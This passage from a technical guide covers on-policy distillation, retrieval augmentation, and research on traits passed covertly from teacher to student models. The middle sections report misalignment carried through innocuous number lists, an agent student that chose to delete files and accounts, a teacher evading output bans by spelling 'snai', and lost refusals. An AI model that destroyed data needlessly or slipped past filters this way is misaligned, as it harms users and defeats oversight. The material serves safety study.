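If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities were swapped, the signal would be about +1.79. The average signal over the tokens the student might have picked equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising that average lowers the divergence.

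Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because the ice melts. A small Qwen model treated it as arithmetic. A larger one, acting as teacher, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning, but didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

### What the denser signal saves

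GRPO gives every token in a 300-token letter the same advantage, based on one score for the whole letter. On-policy distillation gives 300 separate signals. This makes it much cheaper, as figures from Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab show:

| Compared with | Result | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Qwen3) | 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, against 67.6% in 17,920 | about 10 times |
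| More training on teacher answers (Thinking Machines Lab) | From 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | 9 to 30 times |
| Reinforcement learning (Thinking Machines Lab) | Same score as a model trained with reinforcement learning | 50 to 100 times |

The middle row rests on an extrapolation. Thinking Machines Lab trained on 400,000 prompts and estimated that reaching 70% the same way would take about 2 million. The saving is ninefold if the teacher's answers already exist, and about thirtyfold if the developer has to generate them.

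In the last row, Thinking Machines Lab first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of its own starting model. The copy caught up in under 10 updates, while the original had needed 70. But the teacher had to learn the good behaviour through reinforcement learning before distillation could copy it. Distillation therefore reduces the total training only for someone who already has a suitable teacher or plans to train several students from the same one.

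Sang and colleagues studied a different scarce resource, problems with checkable answers. They had a fixed set of mathematics problems and a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The student scored 75.9% on a mathematics test when they used the problems to train it directly with reinforcement learning. It scored 79.3% when they instead used the problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilled that teacher into the student. Distilling from the same teacher without reinforcement learning gave only 71.5%, so size alone didn't make it a good teacher. If the agency had a few hundred solved rent-reduction cases, these results suggest using them to train the larger model first.

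The student can also learn from its answers more than once. In *An RL View of OPD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the loss so that the student could keep learning from its older answers. Using only the first 25% of the batches of new text, their version did about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation.

### A model as its own teacher

The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of its internal documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on general prompts unrelated to the documents. IFEval recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

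The agency could do the same after fine-tuning on its letters, with the starting model as the teacher. This might recover some lost refusals if the prompts included dangerous requests, but Thinking Machines Lab didn't test that.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses another version of distillation for its Composer 2.5 model. According to Hugging Face, Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt, and the model with the hint teaches the same model without it. An agency with a long prompt about tone could in principle use this method to train the tone into the model, then shorten the prompt.

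### When the teacher doesn't help

A teacher with better scores can fail to improve the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first teacher was the same student after further reinforcement learning, and distilling from it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. It scored slightly higher than the first, but distilling from it didn't improve the student at all.

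Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, using the 7-billion-parameter model to teach the small model that had been through reinforcement learning. The student lost nearly everything it had learned from reinforcement learning, even though its teacher scored higher. The researchers conclude that a teacher needs abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training, and a way of reasoning close enough to the student's own for the student to follow.

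One early sign of trouble is that the overlap between the two models' most probable next tokens doesn't grow. It rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful training and stayed flat in the failed run. The agency could track this overlap for the first few dozen updates and stop training if it doesn't rise.

A teacher's scores can also become unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a student falls into a loop and repeats the same phrase, the teacher also gives the next repetition a high probability, so the student receives almost no penalty. Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the behaviour is probable under the teacher, but behaviour that is probable after a bad start may still be bad.

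The problem grows with length. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, starting at the ends of the answers. This is unlikely to affect letters of 300 tokens, but it might affect an assistant that works through many steps with tools.

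### Fixes for unstable training

A signal based on a logarithm has no lower limit. If the student gives a token 0.6 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the signal is about −13.3, over seven times as strong as in the earlier example. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues compared remedies on a small model, using its average score on three mathematics tests:

| Training | Average score |
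|---|---|
| None | 41.3 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.8 |
| Limit on extreme signals | 47.9 |
| Extreme signals ignored | 47.7 |
| Their full method | 49.9 |

Their method uses the ordinary signal where the teacher broadly agrees with the student's token. Elsewhere it uses forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens, and it sometimes has the student continue from an opening the teacher wrote. Using only forward KL over those few tokens ruined the model, which scored 1.4. NVIDIA used a simpler method in the second round of distillation for one of its models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a change to the target that keeps the signal from falling below about −0.22.

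Some apparent disagreement between teacher and student arises only because they split the same text into different tokens. The two models may split the marker that opens a reasoning passage differently, for example, and the teacher then gives a low probability to a valid token. When Fu and colleagues excluded such markers, the average mathematics score rose from 36.4 to 40.7. Their main proposal, which compares the models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of one, reached 41.7 without excluding anything. An organisation should therefore check how its models split these markers before trying a more elaborate method.

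Laboratories disagree about how many tokens to compare at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the whole vocabulary, because signals from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes software that can do this too, but its developers used only the token the student picked. Li and colleagues found that one sampled token worked about as well as the 4, 16 or 64 most probable ones. Using the whole vocabulary is safer if memory allows, but it doesn't seem essential.

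The best-supported fix is a warm-up, in which the student first trains on some of the teacher's own answers. Li and colleagues used 200,000 of these answers, and the student then learned more from on-policy distillation than it did without the warm-up, staying ahead throughout. In the main experiment by Sang and colleagues, leaving out the warm-up lowered the score from 79.3% to 77.6%, while the warm-up alone scored 76.0%. Both steps therefore help, because the teacher's answers bring the student close enough to learn, and practice on its own text then corrects its mistakes.

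*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a much larger model, shows that the benefit depends on the task:

| Test | Student before | Without warm-up | With warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA had developed the student and its teachers in parallel on different data, and suspects that they had learned to reason differently.

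### Combining specialists into one model

The warm-up mattered to NVIDIA because the company was merging several specialists of the same size into one model, as many of the 2026 recipes do, rather than shrinking a large model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash set this pattern. A general student answered prompts from every specialist's area, and software sent each answer to the right specialist for scoring. By default, Xiaomi also adds a grader's score for the whole answer to the signal for each token.

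Laboratories adopted this method largely to avoid the trade-offs that arise when a single reinforcement learning run trains several skills, and DeepSeek used it to replace a mixed stage of this kind. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* notes that each answer goes to only one teacher, so twelve teachers require no more computation per answer than one. A laboratory can also train the finished student further in each area to produce better teachers for the next round.

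The results are good but uneven. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives these scores, among others:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

NVIDIA distilled more than ten teachers into one student over two rounds. The student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, but it scored 54.0 on a test of command-line use, compared with its teacher's 50.0. For creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, and the student's writing still got worse.

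Lambert and Timbers list three exceptions to this practice from the first half of 2026. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft merged the specialists by fine-tuning on their written answers, then finished with more reinforcement learning. GLM-5 is the second exception, though Hugging Face adds that its successive reinforcement learning stages ended with a round of distillation from an earlier version, which restored skills that had weakened. The third is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose report didn't mention the method. *P²-MOPD* (2026) lists a Kimi report from 2026 among the adopters, so Moonshot may have adopted it later. NVIDIA used the method for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the Lightning model released with it.

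Merging the specialists' weights may achieve most of what distillation does with less compute. Chang and colleagues had five specialists in image-related tasks, all trained from one starting model that scored 58.1 on average. Fifty updates of distillation raised that model's score to 66.5. Combining the specialists' weight changes in equal shares, without further training, gave 67.6. Fifty distillation updates to the merged model then raised its score to 69.8, close to the 70.9 average of the best specialist in each area. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged weights directly from a few hundred of the specialists' answers. Both methods need specialists trained from the same starting model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cautions that gains from merging weights are less reliable in large language models, and uses merging only to prepare for distillation.

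A student can nearly match its teacher on the training tasks and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with teachers made from the same model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of problem but fell 8.6 percentage points below the starting model on harder ones. The teachers had fallen 11.4 points on the harder problems, so the students might have inherited the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which did better than the starting model on most of the tests. Its students still ended 3 points below their starting level on the harder problems, so a stronger teacher isn't enough to prevent the loss.

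The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues combined a more capable teacher with broader training prompts. An agency that distils a small model from a large one should therefore include among the practice prompts both its usual emails about boilers and its rare and difficult ones, such as an email about a joint tenant who has moved out and stopped paying.

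## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Even if the practice letters a teacher generates for the agency are accurate and polite, training on them could change the student in unintended ways. A student can acquire a teacher's preferences, and even its misbehaviour, from text unrelated to either.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, were the first to describe this effect in language models. The journal *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment had four steps:

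1. The researchers gave a GPT-4.1 model a system prompt that made it love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue short lists of numbers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers in a fixed format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.

The student came to prefer owls too, and the same happened with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed through code and written solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues searched the data for hints of the trait, by hand and with language models, but couldn't reliably find any. They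 call the effect subliminal learning.

Misalignment passed on in the same way. A teacher with emergent misalignment wrote number lists, the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still gave harmful answers. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how this depends on the amount of data. Their teacher had a system prompt that made it evil, and the students answered 300 open questions:

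| Number lists used for training | Unsafe answers (judge models) | Unsafe answers (human readers) |
|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 from the evil teacher | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 from the evil teacher | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A small pilot can therefore make a dataset look much safer than it is. As in the insecure-code experiment, the students were about as likely as before to begin their answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

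### Why a shared starting point matters

Preferences transferred from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. They also transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The Qwen student's failure to pick up the preference for owls suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could detect.

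A model uses the same weights to generate numbers and to answer questions about animals, so a change to the weights that makes it favor owls also slightly shifts the numbers it generates. When a copy of the original model is trained to reproduce that shift, its weights tend to change in the same way, and it also comes to favor owls. A different model would reproduce the shift through different changes to its weights.

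Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small training step. In simplified form, suppose training made the teacher by changing the starting weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J(x) describe how the outputs for prompt x respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J(x)Δ_T. A student with the same starting weights takes one small step, of size η, to reduce that difference:

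$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student's change can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, this depends on both models having the same J at the start. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the overlap can be negative.

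The effect is clear in small image classifiers. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher without seeing any digits or the teacher's outputs for them. In a similar experiment, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found that the student's accuracy fell from about 50% to chance once the teacher's weights had moved too far from the starting weights the two models shared, even though the teacher was still about 95% accurate.

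### What the student learns

The proof doesn't fully explain the owl experiment, because a teacher with an owl prompt has exactly the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a fixed direction that, when added to a model's internal signals, pushes its behaviour towards some trait. They calculated two such vectors:

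$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_0(\text{trait}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_S(\text{neutral}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

Here h₀ is the starting model's internal signal and h_S is the trained student's, each under a system prompt that is either neutral or gives the model the trait. The first vector is the average effect of the trait prompt, and the second is the average effect of training on the numbers. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. For a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, their similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

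Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. When the vector was added to a model with no trait prompt, that model wrote numbers that passed on the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the student's new preference. A single direction therefore explains most, but not all, of the effect.

This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals, and the four that had no effect when their vectors were added directly, including rabbits and giraffes, didn't transfer. The account also suggests why the numbers work only within one model. Adding an owl vector makes a model talk about owls, and it also shifts the numbers the model produces in a meaningless way specific to that model.

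Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the signal builds up. They scored each number list by how much more probable it was under the biased prompt than under neutral ones. The average score for lists the biased teacher wrote is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. A list's score only weakly predicted the effect of one update on that list (correlations between 0.05 and 0.27). When they trained students on groups of lists for 200 updates, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. The signal is in the whole collection, which helps explain why reading individual examples reveals so little.

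Liu and colleagues also penalised movement along the trait's direction during training. This cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the number task. But a developer has to know which trait to measure, so the method offers little protection against traits that nobody suspects.

### How reliably traits transfer

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main finding but found that it varies a great deal. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. With numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Yet students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than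 the control did. Chess moves passed traits on less strongly than numbers.

Transfer depends just as much on training settings. Several groups had found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and one concluded that LoRA created the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that had a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA. They reported each method at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures don't show what is typical.

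Feng and colleagues think the cause is constraint in general. Penalties on large weight changes and more unique examples also strengthened transfer. Full fine-tuning could pass on the trait too, but needed far more data. A constrained student may be less able to fit each list separately and so learn the simple bias behind all of them. This gives the agency a trade-off, because LoRA also better protects refusals when the training data is small and harmless.

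### What filtering misses

Banning the output that carries a trait can reduce how much of it a student inherits, but may not remove it. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested bans on a teacher with a preference for snails that was supposed to write only numbers. When they banned digits, it wrote "Snail". When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote words such as "snill". Their widest ban cut the trait passed to a student to a quarter. Rewording text isn't a reliable defence either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a preference for dolphins only paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points.

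Inherited behavior has more serious consequences in models that take actions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes a Llama teacher that was trained to delete files and accounts, then used to write plans for harmless jobs such as listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. On tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate was 6.9% for a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions instead.

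When the software carried out the actions, 33.9% of the student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control. The results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the first test. A second model that checked the filtered plans removed only one in 1,200, and transfer didn't fall.

The filter may even have helped pass the habit on. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but hardly any of the control teachers', so the selection of surviving plans could itself carry information. Some habits transfer less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more.

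### A teacher's attitude to harm

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The agency would probably use a large model from one developer to train a small one from another. Tang and Yen studied that situation in *Imprinting* (2026), using ordinary correct answers instead of numbers.

Tang and Yen made two versions of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, by training it on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In a test where the model acts as a manager and must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people, one version avoided the harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

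Three smaller models learned from these answers, and all three moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Granite-4.1-8B, from a different developer, IBM, did so 28% and 52% of the time. A second pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, had weaker effects, and almost none on Granite.

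Tang and Yen then looked for the part of the text that carried the attitude. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the two students, measured here in percentage points of harm avoidance:

| Positions left out of training | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
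|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Those where the teachers differed | 19.6 | 9.5 |

The gap also remained when a third model reworded all the answers. Later safety training didn't remove it. After DPO, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 39% of the time, compared with 52% for a student of the unmodified teacher. SFT on safety data cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student tested.

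The attitude passed on even in on-policy distillation, where there is no teacher-written text to filter. The gaps were smaller, at 7 and 9 points. *Distill to Detect* (2026) found that on-policy distillation needed fewer examples to pass on a hidden bias than training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs did.

These results are consistent with the failure of the owl preference to transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen. Number lists seem to transmit a preference through quirks of one model, but an explanation in English can also reflect an attitude through emphasis and word choice, which other models can learn. Tang and Yen haven't shown that the transfer happens this way. However it happens, using a student from another developer isn't a reliable safeguard.

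### Refusals lost during distillation

A student can inherit weak refusals from its teacher. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), teachers with artificially weakened refusals passed some of this weakness to their students through entirely harmless data. But a student can also lose its own refusals even when its teacher's are intact, much as a model does in ordinary fine-tuning.

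Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, using harmless instructions from Dolly. They did this once with the chat template and once with plain text. They always used the chat template when testing. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where each student got worst:

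| Student | Before | Distilled with plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On these tests, ordinary SFT on the same data with the chat template did about as much damage to Gemma and Qwen as distillation did, at 53.2% and 31.9%, so the teacher's probabilities can't be the main cause of the damage in those two models. For Llama, SFT gave 22.5%, and distillation seems to have added to the loss.

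Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but their figures suggest that the combination of student and teacher templates matters more. Gemma's rate stayed between 16.9% and 18.3% when only the student or only the teacher used the chat template.

Training in plain text gave smaller gains on the intended task and protected refusals less well when the test also used plain text. In that test, Gemma complied with 41.0% of the harmful requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The agency needs the same template in training and daily use anyway, so it should keep the chat template and mix in refusals, as in ordinary SFT.

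In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on about 28,000 of OpenAI o1-mini's responses to dangerous prompts in ten languages. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, while a small rise for Llama-3-8B could have been chance. About a third of the responses were careful partial answers on sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals. Removing these from the training data made two of the students safer than they had been before distillation. The agency should therefore use refusals that clearly decline, preferably the student's own.

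### Checking the teacher and keeping records

The agency should test the teacher before collecting any answers from it. Refusal tests aren't enough, because Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher refused harmful requests about as often as the original model. The agency could also ask it what to do about a family with a baby and no heating when waiting a week would halve the repair bill. It should ask the student the same questions after training on the full dataset, since a small trial run may not reveal the problem.

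The teacher's instructions also need checking. In the owl experiment, the trait came from a system prompt that the student never saw. If the agency tells the teacher to keep repair costs down while it writes practice letters, the student may learn to put cost first even if no letter mentions money. Deleting the instruction from the training data wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* argues that safety evaluations may need to cover where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. For each batch of letters, the agency should record the teacher's exact version, any fine-tuning, its full system prompt and the practice emails. It should also record which model, if any, reworded the answers and how many answers each filter removed. If the finished assistant starts telling tenants that urgent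 repairs can wait, staff can use these records to find the batches that came from the same teacher or prompt, then retrain without them to see whether the habit disappears.

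## How retrieval augmentation works and how it fails

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, but the retrieved text still changes how the model behaves. A model with search can state the wrong rule with a citation, and it can answer dangerous requests that it would refuse without the retrieved documents.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and connected a search system to a model that wrote the answers. For question x, the probability of answer y was roughly

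$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where p(z|x) is the weight the search system gives passage z and p(y|x,z) is the probability of the answer once the model has read that passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the answering model together with the part of the search system that reads questions. Most systems now skip this training and paste the best few passages into the prompt of an unchanged model.

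### From documents to a cited answer

The agency's 900 pages contain about 450,000 words. Software first splits the text into passages, since a whole policy is too long to compare with one email. Passages of 250 words each would number about 1,800. Cutting at a fixed length can separate a rule from its exception, so it is better to cut at section headings or let neighbouring passages overlap.

Each passage should keep the title of its policy and the date the rule took effect. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked models questions that identified research papers only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Restoring the titles and abstracts around the retrieved paragraphs raised the scores of four of the five models.

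The software then builds an index. One kind works by words, usually with a scoring rule called BM25:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{idf}(w)\, \frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here f(w,d) is the number of times word w of email q occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The constants k and b limit how much a passage gains from repeating a word or from being long. The factor idf(w) is larger for rare words. In a common version, a word found in 9 of the 1,800 passages has an idf of about 5.2 and a word found in half of them has 0.7, so "subletting" counts for far more than "tenant".

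Word search fails when the tenant and the rulebook use different words. An email about a bedroom wall turning black may share no useful word with the passage on mould. The other kind of index handles this better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues scored passages with

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

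where d(z) is the vector of the passage and q(x) that of the question. The product is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions.

Vector search can miss an exact form number or a surname, which word search finds easily. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore describe using both as a robust default. One way to merge the two rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage the score

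$$\sum_i \frac{1}{c + \text{rank}_i}$$

with c often set to 60. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317. One that comes first by words and eighth by vectors scores 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311, and ends up just behind it.

A second model then reranks the top 20 or so passages by reading each one alongside the email. Reranking is slower than comparing precomputed vectors but more precise. The software then places the best few passages in the prompt. Adding many more can make the output worse, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

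Finally, the model writes its answer and cites the numbered passages it used. Software can check that each cited passage exists and that any quoted words appear in it. Checking whether the passage supports the statement is harder, and an employee of the agency should do it.

### How agents and long prompts have changed practice

A pipeline like this searches once, and its query may be a poor one. An email about a leak, a missed appointment and compensation, for example, needs three searches. By 2026 many systems let the model write a query, read the results and decide whether to search again, which Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG. The 2026 retrieval track at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, asked for cited reports of up to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes seven versions of such an agent entered in the track.

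Repeated search often helps. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), it beat simple retrieval on questions about cancer patients' records, by 5 percentage points at level 2 and 16 at level 3. But *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found no overall winner between an agent and a well-tuned fixed pipeline, and the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much.

Some agents search files without an index. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary command-line tools for searching raw files. It correctly answered 80.0% of 830 difficult research questions, compared with 69.0% when it searched a vector index, and the full run cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. The method works poorly on large collections. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points when the collection grew from 100,000 to 200,000 documents,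 and at 400,000 it was 37.5%.

Handing the file search to a second agent can also go wrong. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026) found that questions about program code were answered correctly 65.2% of the time with a vector index and 46.2% of the time with a delegated search. About 42% of the delegated search's failures happened when one agent passed its findings to the other, and most of these ended in a fluent, confident and wrong answer.

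The program that runs the agent matters about as much as the index. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 116 questions about long conversations. Word search beat vector search in all ten combinations of model and program when the results went straight into the prompt. But with the same word search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another. The set-up that scored 76.7% appears to have scored 94.0% in the paper's second experiment, so small differences in these results deserve little trust.

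Longer prompts have made it possible to skip search for some collections. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, giving the model the whole book beat repeated search by 4.4% on average and a single search by 10.9%, when the book fitted in the prompt. All three methods were less accurate on longer books. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), long prompts cost roughly 26 times as much as retrieval, not counting some of the cost of the search itself. They averaged about 248,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 8,500 for retrieval.

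The agency should still search its rulebook, but it can use the extra room in the prompt to include an entire ten-page policy once the search has found the right one. When an email raises several matters, the agency can let the model search two or three times.

### Estimating the agency's accuracy

Suppose search finds the right passage for 85% of emails. The model drafts a correct reply 95% of the time when it has that passage and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then

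$$0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.8525$$

or about 85%. Of 1,000 emails a month, about 105 would get a wrong draft because search had missed the passage, and about 43 because the model had misused the right one. Raising the search rate to 95% would bring accuracy to about 92%. Raising the model's accuracy with the right passage to 99% would bring it only to about 89%, so the agency should work on search first.

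The 30% is the least certain of these figures. Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% accuracy on one set of questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time were right 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Those questions were about public facts, which a model is more likely to have learned in pretraining than one agency's repair rules.

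Retrieval can also stop a model from using information it learned in training. In *MuninAI* (2026), three models did worse with a fixed set of retrieved abstracts than with none. When the right abstract was missing, two of them often concluded that the information was unavailable and declined questions they could sometimes answer from memory. The third usually stopped without giving an answer.

The agency would be better off if the model declined to draft a reply when the passage was missing. If it passed all those emails to an employee, correct drafts would fall from about 85% to 81% of emails, but wrong drafts would fall from about 148 a month to 43, and staff would know which 150 emails they had to answer themselves.

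The calculation also assumes that each reply needs one passage. If a reply needs two and search finds each independently 85% of the time, it finds both only 72% of the time. Real searches can do much worse. Banerjee and colleagues used questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all the facts for only 19%.

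GPT-5 answered 60% of a 50-question sample correctly with these ten passages, and 86% when the prompt contained every article it needed, mixed with 20 others. The gap includes all the accuracy lost because the search missed evidence. Banerjee and colleagues used only vector search, and a system that also searched by keyword or split each question into parts might have found more.

### Wrong answers despite retrieval

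Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. A passage that gives the income limit for a couple isn't sufficient for a question about a tenant with three children, though it is on the right subject. Large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient passages but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages were insufficient.

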